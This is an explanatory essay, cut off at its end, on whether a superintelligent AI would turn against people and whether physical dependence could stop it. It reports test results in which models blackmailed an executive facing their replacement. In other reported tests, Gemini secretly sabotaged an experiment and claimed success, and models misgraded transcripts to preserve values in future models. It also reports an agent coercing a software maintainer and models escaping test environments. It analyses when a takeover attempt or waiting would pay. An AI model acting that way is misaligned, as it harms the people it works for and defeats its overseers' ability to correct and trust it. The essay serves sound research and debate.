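# Would a superintelligent AI be hostile to humans, and could physical limits stop it?

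## The two questions in dispute

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning and dealing with people. Nobody has built one yet. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried in the early decades of computing that people might lose control of their machines, and the worry has since grown into a field of research. Two questions remain in dispute. The first is whether a superintelligence would act against people at all, and the second is whether physical limits could stop it if it did. Software needs electricity, chips and buildings, and human workers supply all of them, so some researchers and writers doubt that even a hostile superintelligence could determine what happens to humanity. Others think that a capable enough system would get whatever it lacked from people by paying, persuading or deceiving them.

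On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. His posts brought the dispute to more than 100 million people overnight. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources", as Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

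Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and conceded that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both statements, but cautioned that nobody was describing an imminent threat. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks in *AISN #81* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, public attention to AI risk rose sharply over the next few days, and heads of leading AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown.

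Many readers took the exchange for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But Coxon had little to gain, having quit two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is some evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate" in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Yet Hinton has also told CNN that anybody who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* includes that remark alongside estimates as high as 99.99%. It seems safest to read these figures as a measure of how worried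 well-informed people are.

A single percentage also doesn't show which question its author has answered. Hubinger's remark about alignment concerns whether an AI would want to harm humans, while Coxon's remark about hacking and resources concerns whether it could. Sceptics also differ over which of these they doubt. The essay *Alignment will happen by default* doubts that an AI would want to, arguing that the reasoning current models write out is mostly honest. Others doubt that it could, and ask why nobody would just turn it off. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, finds this second doubt implausible because a system able to design a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself to a data centre where nobody would shut it down.

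Some positions fit neither camp. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but still expects serious harm from giving them hacking tools and letting them run unsupervised for days. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the question of motive has misled people, because many find a rogue superintelligence implausible and so dismiss the whole danger. For Nielsen, the danger lies in the power the technology would give to whoever or whatever used it.

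### What people mean by hostility

Hostility in the strict sense means acting against human interests on purpose, whether from malice or because of a conflict. In loose use, the word also covers indifference. A malicious system would want people to suffer or die for its own satisfaction. A system in conflict with people would have some other goal, and would act against them because they could switch it off or held resources it could use. Most of the research concerns conflict because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival, resources and freedom from interference.

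An indifferent AI could kill everyone without being hostile. Goedecke compares this indifference to paving over an anthill to build a road. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

The distinction matters for the physical half of the dispute because each kind of threat requires different capabilities. A malicious system might need only one well-chosen weapon. A system in conflict with people might need only enough leverage to stop them from interfering, and it might also accept a bargain. The case of an indifferent system assumes the least about motives but requires the most physical capability, because killing people as a by-product of industry takes industry on a scale that alters the air, the land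 or the food supply. Machines would already have to have escaped most of their physical limits to build it.

### What would count as decisive

"Doom" is no more precise than "hostility". Some people who give a figure for it mean literal extinction, as Axios noted, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The essay *Varieties of doom* argues that lumping these outcomes together also lumps together the threats that might lead to them. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, distinguished loss of control from mass death. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that if this happens "then most people could die".

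At least four outcomes need separate names. The mildest is serious damage from which society recovers. For example, an attack might black out a region or cripple a hospital system, after which people would repair the equipment and regain control of the software. Such an attack could kill thousands but would leave human institutions in charge.

The next possibility is a loss of control that people can reverse only with great difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which left open whether a path might be found later. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers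 uses a much broader definition, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). It requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so one misbehaving program in one company could qualify.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the wording of the 2026 definition to separate two cases. Governments need plans for regaining control when doing so is extremely costly, and at the top of his scale those plans include shutting down electricity and production and accepting catastrophic collateral damage. When regaining control is impossible, no response plan helps, so only work done beforehand is useful.

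The impossible cases involve permanent disempowerment, a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, with or without mass death. Gruetzemacher expects such cases to range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and stresses that they need not end in extinction. They could come about if one actor gained what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. People might also depend on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills, or the collective will, to switch them off. And according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humans can lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. So even if no machine could conquer the world, people might still lose control of it.

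Extinction is the last outcome and physically the hardest to bring about. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, holds that it "wouldn't be that easy". Goedecke dismisses this point because a government that expected AI to kill 99% of people would adopt the same policies as one that expected it to kill everyone. That is a fair point about policy but a weaker one about mechanism, because reaching the last survivors takes different means from reaching everyone else, and a system that still needed human technicians would be killing the people who keep it running. Physical dependence therefore protects well against extinction but poorly against disempowerment, in which the technicians stay alive and at work.

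In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. Agents at the time consistently failed at longer tasks. They also could not dependably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, which they would need to do to copy themselves. Bengio and colleagues noted that the length of task an agent could handle on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Part of their assessment was soon outdated. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

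### How the questions combine

Bengio and colleagues hold that a loss of control would require three things: capabilities that can undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that provides access and opportunity. Propensity concerns whether an AI would undermine human control, while capabilities and environment determine whether it could. People largely control the environment, because they decide whether a given system gets a bank account, a cloud subscription or a connection to the power grid.

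A chain of probabilities makes the structure plainer. Assume that someone has built a superintelligence. Let C stand for conflict, meaning that the system acts against people on purpose; M for its having the means to do them lasting harm; and F for the failure of the human response. Then:

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(M given C) × P(F given C and M)

The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic. Probabilities of 40%, 30% and 50% give a 6% chance of catastrophe. Someone who doubts the motive might choose 5%, 60% and 50%, which gives 1.5%. Someone who expects conflict but trusts the physical limits might choose 60%, 5% and 50%, which also gives 1.5%. These two people reach the same total for different reasons, so they should react differently to new evidence. An experiment that caught models plotting against their developers should alarm the person who doubted the motive but hardly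 move the one who trusted the limits. News of a factory that ran for a year without workers should have the opposite effect.

The formula is valid only if each later number is conditional on the earlier ones, so estimating the three separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose there are 100 possible superintelligences, and 40 have aims opposed to people's. Of those 40, 12 have the means to do lasting harm, and people would fail to stop 6 of the 12. If all 40 act, there are 34 failed attempts and 6 catastrophes. If each system instead forecasts its chances perfectly and acts only when it will win, six act and all six succeed. The total risk is still 6%, but P(C) has fallen from 40% to 6%, and the other two factors have risen to 100%. An analyst who saw that open conflict was rare and multiplied that 6% by the earlier 30% (12 of 40) and 50% (6 of 12) would estimate the risk at 0.9% instead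 of 6%. The 94 systems behaving well would include 34 that had opposed aims and were waiting for a chance to succeed.

No real system could forecast that well. Even so, a system that expects to lose has reason to wait or to cooperate. Gruetzemacher builds on this to argue that credible defences deter takeover attempts by making any plan more uncertain. If so, better defences would reduce the number of attempts as well as their success. But waiting can also help a system gain the means for a takeover, because people tend to give more access to systems that have behaved well. A system that expected its developers to retrain or replace it soon might also make an attempt now despite poor odds, because it would have no chance later.

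### The two positions

People who trust the physical limits can grant that a superintelligence would be hostile and far cleverer than any human, and answer that thinking alone cannot move matter. At global scale, an AI system would depend on data centres, networks, robots, factories and power plants, the five dependencies that Gruetzemacher lists. Today people build, fuel and repair all of these, and can intervene at each. A system that killed its workforce would soon lose its electricity, and one that threatened its workers would be threatening the people who control its power supply. The journalist Timothy B. Lee therefore advises keeping physical assets under human control, a safeguard that would not require solving alignment first.

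Those on the other side answer that the people who operate the switches take instructions over networks, from senders they seldom meet. A capable agent could earn money, hire or persuade people, break into computers and obtain computing power without owning any machines, and most of its helpers would never learn whom they were working for. To shut it off, people would have to notice the problem, agree on it and find every copy, while a better strategist than any of them worked to prevent all three. The system could also wait and keep looking like a good product, because companies are already building robots and automating factories for commercial reasons, and the dependence on human labour that protects people now could shrink every year. It might never need to attack the power stations, since people could go on running them as employees of companies it controlled.

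## Why an AI without malice might still act against people

Researchers who expect conflict without malice imagine a system with a harmless goal and work out what it would need to achieve that goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

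Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, illustrates this with a robot built only to play chess. If somebody turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so being turned off is one of the worst outcomes by its own standard. More computing power would let it play more and better chess, which gives it a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Its goal gives it no reason to care who gets hurt, and Omohundro expected it to behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

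This only works if the robot pursues its goal consistently, and Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would make itself consistent. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would drive in circles and burn fuel without ever ending up better off by its own lights. A system that could inspect and rewrite its own code would have reason to remove such loops. According to a standard theorem in economics, an agent without exploitable inconsistencies behaves as if it gives every outcome a number U, its utility, and then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

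Expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given the action) × U(outcome)

Such an agent would also protect U from change, because a later version that valued something else would work for that instead. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. For example, an agent might add to its goals a desire to take revenge even at a loss, and show this to its rivals as a deterrent.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If so, even a very intelligent AI might not realise that chess isn't worth such extreme measures. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational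 in some deep sense, but he could still plan very well. Bostrom adds that even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a system could plan very well without grasping them.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't address which ones people are likely to build. In a separate claim about engineering, Bostrom thought it was probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi than one that cares about human welfare.

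The other half of Bostrom's paper concerns instrumental convergence and lists five means that would help with a very wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom attaches conditions to most of them. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on. An agent with access to reliable experts may not need more intelligence. An agent with rivals of similar power faces strategic complications that Bostrom admits nobody fully understands.

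An agent with a modest goal may still have reason to acquire resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count. But Bostrom notes that this follows only if acquiring the extra resources has no relevant downside for the agent, and a war with humanity would put the paperclips at risk.

Bostrom's conclusion is conditional too. A pi-calculating superintelligence might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". So the first step of the argument is that most goals give an agent reason to seek power, and the second is that seeking power gives the agent reason to attack people.

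### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts the first step in mathematical terms. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

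Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of (best total reward obtainable from s − reward at s itself)

The subtraction removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Under this definition, money gives people power because it helps with many goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because handcuffs hinder most goals.

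A small example shows where the tendency to seek power comes from. An agent can go left, which shuts it down permanently, or right, which lets it choose among three other end states and stay in the one it picks. The agent cares about the long run, so only the end state matters. If the values of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest value. Three of the four lie to the right, so going right is best three times in four. With 99 end states to the right, going right would be best 99 times in 100. The agent doesn't need to fear death for this to hold, because shutdown is just one of the possible outcomes.

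Turner and colleagues get a similar result without assuming anything about how likely each goal is. Any four different values can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest value lands on shutdown in 6 of them and on one of the three states to the right in the other 18. When they write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most of the reshuffled versions of each reward function. They prove that most versions favour one side whenever its options include a copy of the other side's options plus something extra. In Pac-Man, for example, a ghost can end the game at once, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run possibilities open. Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid immediate death, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the game's actual score.

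The result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about its next step would have no such tendency at the fork, provided the next steps on each side had equally random rewards. The theorem also assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, and irregular randomness in the environment can break the symmetry that the proof relies on.

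Trained systems differ from the theorem's agents in ways that matter more. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, so a count over all reward functions is not a forecast of what a company will build. At the fork, suppose that the four values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the designers add 0.5 to the value of shutdown. Shutdown then becomes the best choice about 73% of the time. (A machine so keen to switch itself off would be of little use, which gives some idea of why choosing the right reward is hard.)

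The choice that the theorem models also involves no people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. Their theorem is good evidence that avoiding shutdown doesn't require a human-like survival instinct, but much weaker evidence about what any particular trained model will do.

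### Having power and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are like a random draw from all possible desires, and finds that surprisingly little follows. His first objection is that Bostrom treats what would be useful to have as what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth to him. Likewise, a superintelligence whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to develop advanced technology first. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related problem that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is for something to "promote" a goal.

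Gallow then uses decision theory to show that, in a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the acts are. With more acts, or with a series of choices, the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that offer more choices later.

The bias towards later choices is the same effect as at the fork, so Gallow and Turner's group agree about the basic mathematics, but they disagree about what it means for survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it lives. An agent with random desires is likely to play, because more of the possible plans involve playing, even though each round carries a one-in-six chance of death. Gallow also points out that Turner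 and colleagues, like many others who have formalised the argument, leave out the possibility that an agent cares about how it reaches an outcome. An agent that loved calculating pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to destroy humanity.

I think the random draw is the weak point in this argument. Gallow assumes that knowing how much the agent values one possible world doesn't help us predict how much it values any other. But an agent that likes a world with a thousand proved theorems will usually like a world with a thousand and one even more. Goals like this can be achieved to a greater or lesser extent, and more resources usually help an agent achieve more. The chess robot and the pi calculator have such goals, as would a system trained to increase a company's profits. So Gallow's result counts heavily against the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome for a mind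 we know nothing about, but much less against the worry about a system with a known, open-ended goal.

Gallow also concedes almost entirely one item on Bostrom's list, that an agent will tend to preserve its desires. Suppose that an agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires in a way that will make it choose the first prize. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires, so if the values of the results are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three. Gallow accepts that such an agent might not let people shut it down to change what it wants.

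Even that concession is now disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to any of its goals.

One reply, quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, is that people will probably build systems that judge the whole future by the systems' current values. Humans are roughly like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not. Such a system would judge a future in which it has abandoned its goal to be bad, so it would have reason to resist that change now. The paper therefore seems to me to refute a claim about every rational agent without ruling out resistance from the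 kind of system people are likely to build.

### Weak goals and human motives

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether superhuman systems would pursue any goal so single-mindedly. (X-risk is short for existential risk.) Nothing physical can compute the best action in every situation, so every real system falls somewhere on a spectrum. Grace's spectrum runs from a thermostat to a system that pursues a room temperature of 68 degrees so thoroughly that it upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire. Much useful software might fall well short of that extreme. For example, a household robot could run on a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would tidy the house reliably but would not look for strange new ways to do so, and none of its rules would lead it to redesign itself.

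Grace expects the market to favour something in between. Customers want to hand over an objective and have the system work out the strategy, which rewards goal-directedness. But they do not want the disasters that follow from a slightly wrong objective, and employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace also doubts that self-correction always leads to consistency. A system might prefer apples to bananas, rate bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a conflict over oranges and lowers their value to match the pears, its preferences remain circular.

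The market has moved towards goal-directed systems since Grace wrote. In one of Grace's scenarios, demand was mostly for tools that transform an input without pursuing a goal, but developers have since worked hard on agents that handle ever longer tasks alone. A system that works on a project for days has to notice obstacles and get round them, which a list of reflexes would do badly. That still doesn't make it a maximiser in Omohundro's sense. Grace's question is now one of degree, namely how much goal-directedness dangerous plans require and whether useful systems will have that much. Grace does not find the human case reassuring, because people are already alarming despite being far from perfect maximisers.

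Grace also doubts that an AI's values would necessarily be very different from ours. People who think human values are fragile argue that omitting even one, such as the dislike of boredom, could produce a dreadful future. Grace replies that omitting the nose would ruin a face just as badly, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave it out, and that a system might learn human values about as well as it learns faces. Grace acknowledges that this argument could fail, because training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want. Its real goals could then be almost anything. Experiments can test whether current models ever behave this way.

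In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans evolved by natural selection, a competitive process that gave them both the ability to reason and the desire to dominate rivals. A machine without that history could be brilliant without wanting to dominate anyone.

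Bostrom can agree with nearly all of this. Pinker's claim that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Neither the chess robot nor the agent at the fork wants to dominate, and both seek power only as a means to their other goals. Pinker's objection is a good argument against the malicious machines in films, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence.

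Pinker also objects to stories in which an AI takes an instruction too literally, such as one that floods a town because its task was to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker argues that these stories require a machine clever enough to rewire brains and too stupid to understand what people meant. But a system could understand what people meant and still not care, because understanding and wanting are different things, as Pinker himself insists. Pinker's stronger point is that people would have to be foolish to give such a system control of the world without testing it first. How much protection testing gives depends on whether it can catch a system that knows it is being tested and has a reason to behave well until the tests end.

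### When an attack would pay

Even if an AI has reason to seek power, it may not have reason to attack people. People often seek power by earning money, making allies and winning elections, and most of them never attack anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne draw a comparison with states, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, partly because they may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. An attack is rational only if the AI expects more from it than from trading, waiting or coexisting with people.

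*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models humans and AIs as two players in a game, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by AIs means trying to disempower humans permanently. An attack by humans means anything that stops AIs from pursuing their goals, including shutting them down or retraining them. By that definition, software companies routinely attack their own AI products. If a model shares 40% of a company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the law allows this. The company keeps the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone who might side with the company.

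| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so two rational players both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

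The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein assume that a winner can use what the loser would have consumed, that fighting destroys value, that striking is better than waiting to be struck, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. They concede that other games might fit the situation, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also treat all humans as one player, though many people might be willing to deal with a real AI while others were trying to switch it off.

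Threats of punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing further to lose. A simple legal right not to be deleted would not reliably help either. In one version of Salib and Goldstein's model, that right transfers 1,500 from humans to the AI when people exploit it and it obeys. The AI then gets more from obeying than the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans keep 3,500. But the transfer has to exceed 1,000 to make obeying better for the AI than fighting, and it must still leave humans with more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. If the payoff for a one-sided attack is lowered from 5,000 to 3,999, no transfer can do both.

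One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there would be nobody left to enforce it. Ordinary contracts could still help to keep the peace. People might supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, for example, and then trade again the next year. The gains from continued trade could make peace worth more than conquest.

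The table shows how much trade this would take. Assume that trade adds the same amount to each side's payoff, but only when neither attacks. Once it adds more than 2,000, an AI that is confident humans won't attack does better by keeping the peace. But an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If trade adds 3,000, the AI does better by keeping the peace only if it thinks humans are less than 50% likely to attack. If trade adds 30,000, that limit rises to about 97%. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains to be enormous, and if they are right, keeping the peace could be the AI's better choice even if it thought humans were likely to attack.

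They also argue that people could still have something to sell long after machines surpass them at every task. An AI may gain by leaving some work to people and concentrating on what it does best, an idea economists call comparative advantage. Trade can therefore benefit both sides, but the AI might still gain more by taking over the land, energy and computers that people use.

Everything so far has held the AI's strength fixed. Salib and Goldstein's payoffs already include the risk of defeat, so the effect of growing strength needs a separate calculation. Let p be the AI's chance of winning, W the value to it of the world after a victory, L the value after a defeat, and V the value of not attacking. An attack pays if

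p × W + (1 − p) × L > V, or equivalently p > (V − L)/(W − L), provided that W is greater than L.

With invented values of 100 for victory and 0 for defeat, the threshold depends entirely on what peace is worth to the AI:

| The AI's prospects if it does not attack | Value of not attacking | An attack pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner will probably replace it soon | 10 | 10% |
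| People will probably leave it alone | 60 | 60% |
| It will probably profit from long-term trade | 90 | 90% |

The same system could therefore be safe under one owner and dangerous under another.

The option of waiting also affects whether an AI should attack. Suppose that an AI facing replacement has a 50% chance of winning now and would have a 90% chance in a year. If it plans to wait, its overall chance of winning is 90% multiplied by the chance that nobody replaces it or discovers its intentions in the meantime, so it should wait if that second chance is above about 56%. Good monitoring lowers that chance, which makes waiting less attractive and could lead the AI to attack sooner, when people are better placed to defeat it.

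Salib and Goldstein similarly sort AI systems by strength. People can reliably control the weakest, whatever those systems want. Systems of middling strength have something to gain and something to lose from a fight, and are the ones bargains can influence. The strongest could reliably overpower humanity and might not need anything from it, though Salib and Goldstein think some superintelligences would not be that strong.

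As p approaches 100%, the risk of defeat disappears and the AI compares W directly with V. It then has reason to keep the peace only if peace is worth at least as much to it as victory. That could be true if the AI valued human welfare for its own sake, so that a world without free and living people was worth less to it. It could also be true if the AI still depended on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, and could not maintain those supplies after a victory. Physical limits therefore affect an AI's motives as well as its abilities, and an AI that could replace its human workers would lose one of its reasons for leaving people in charge.

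## What AI systems have done in tests and in the Hugging Face intrusion

In June 2025, researchers at Anthropic and several partner institutions gave language models roughly the choice that these arguments describe. They invented a company, gave each of 16 models access to its email, and told the models to promote American industrial competitiveness. Each model then learned from the emails that the company was abandoning that aim and would replace the model the same day, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge, was hiding an affair. The researchers were looking for what they called agentic misalignment, in which a model chooses a harmful action on its own to reach a goal.

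All 16 models blackmailed Johnson in at least some runs, according to The Batch's *Good Models, Bad Choices*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives rates of 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but sent the threat anyway.

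The researchers also found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals was enough on its own to produce harmful behaviour. When they removed both, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. In a separate scenario at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when the company's new direction clashed with their assigned goal. Explicit orders not to endanger people or use private affairs as leverage cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, according to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*.

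Instrumental convergence predicts most of this behavior, since the models turned harmful when something threatened their goal or their ability to pursue it. It explains less well why some models resorted to blackmail even when the replacement would pursue the same objectives. In a similar test a month earlier, Claude Opus 4 did so in 84% of runs when its successor shared its values, as eWeek reported in *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*. A chess robot that cared only about chess would not object to an equally good successor. Some models wrote that they distrusted the replacement's true intentions, which would fit the instrumental explanation. Others wrote that "self-preservation is critical", which sounds more like something learned from human writing.

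The main criticism is that the scenario was contrived. The researchers told the models that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would change nothing. They acknowledged that they had forced "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces offer more alternatives. In another scenario, which they called "extremely contrived", Johnson was trapped in a server room, and most models cancelled the emergency alert that would have saved him. The Batch concluded that the behaviour reflected corner cases, and that the skill needed to produce it was a sign that existing safeguards worked.

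That is a good reason not to read 96% as a forecast of what an office assistant will do. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the result, because the models' training had evidently not given them a firm rule against blackmail. The artificial setting may even have made them behave better. When the researchers asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged to be tests. (Claude sorted the runs itself, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.)

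### Newer models

Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in the blackmail test. The company now thinks that the behaviour came mostly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, and that later safety training failed to discourage it. That later training consisted mostly of ordinary chat and did not carry over to agents with tools.

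Showing a model examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding written-out ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to 3%. So giving a model a goal does not inevitably lead to blackmail. But a perfect score on a familiar test is limited evidence of safety elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

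*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for other failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, a model at an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment that would alter another model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In one run it reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs. Open interference was much more common. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team each time.

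In another experiment, models read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused to help with mass surveillance or with causing distress to AI systems. They had to judge whether that model had obeyed its operator, and the correct answer was always no. When the prompt added that answering no would help train refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said that training would discourage obedience instead, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%.

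These models appear to have acted on moral objections. They were not protecting their own existence, but the graders tried to preserve certain values in future models, which is close to the goal preservation on Bostrom's list. People cannot rely on a system that overrides them whenever it disagrees, even if its motives seem admirable. The rates call for caution because Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and tailored some scenarios to particular models. The grading transcripts also involved values that Claude models tend to defend, so the much lower error rates of other companies' models don't show that those models are more honest.

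Coercion has also occurred outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. A few months later, a much larger group of agents did something more serious.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

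On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, said in a podcast interview that OpenAI had trained the agents to persist even when a task looked hopeless (Patel, 2026).

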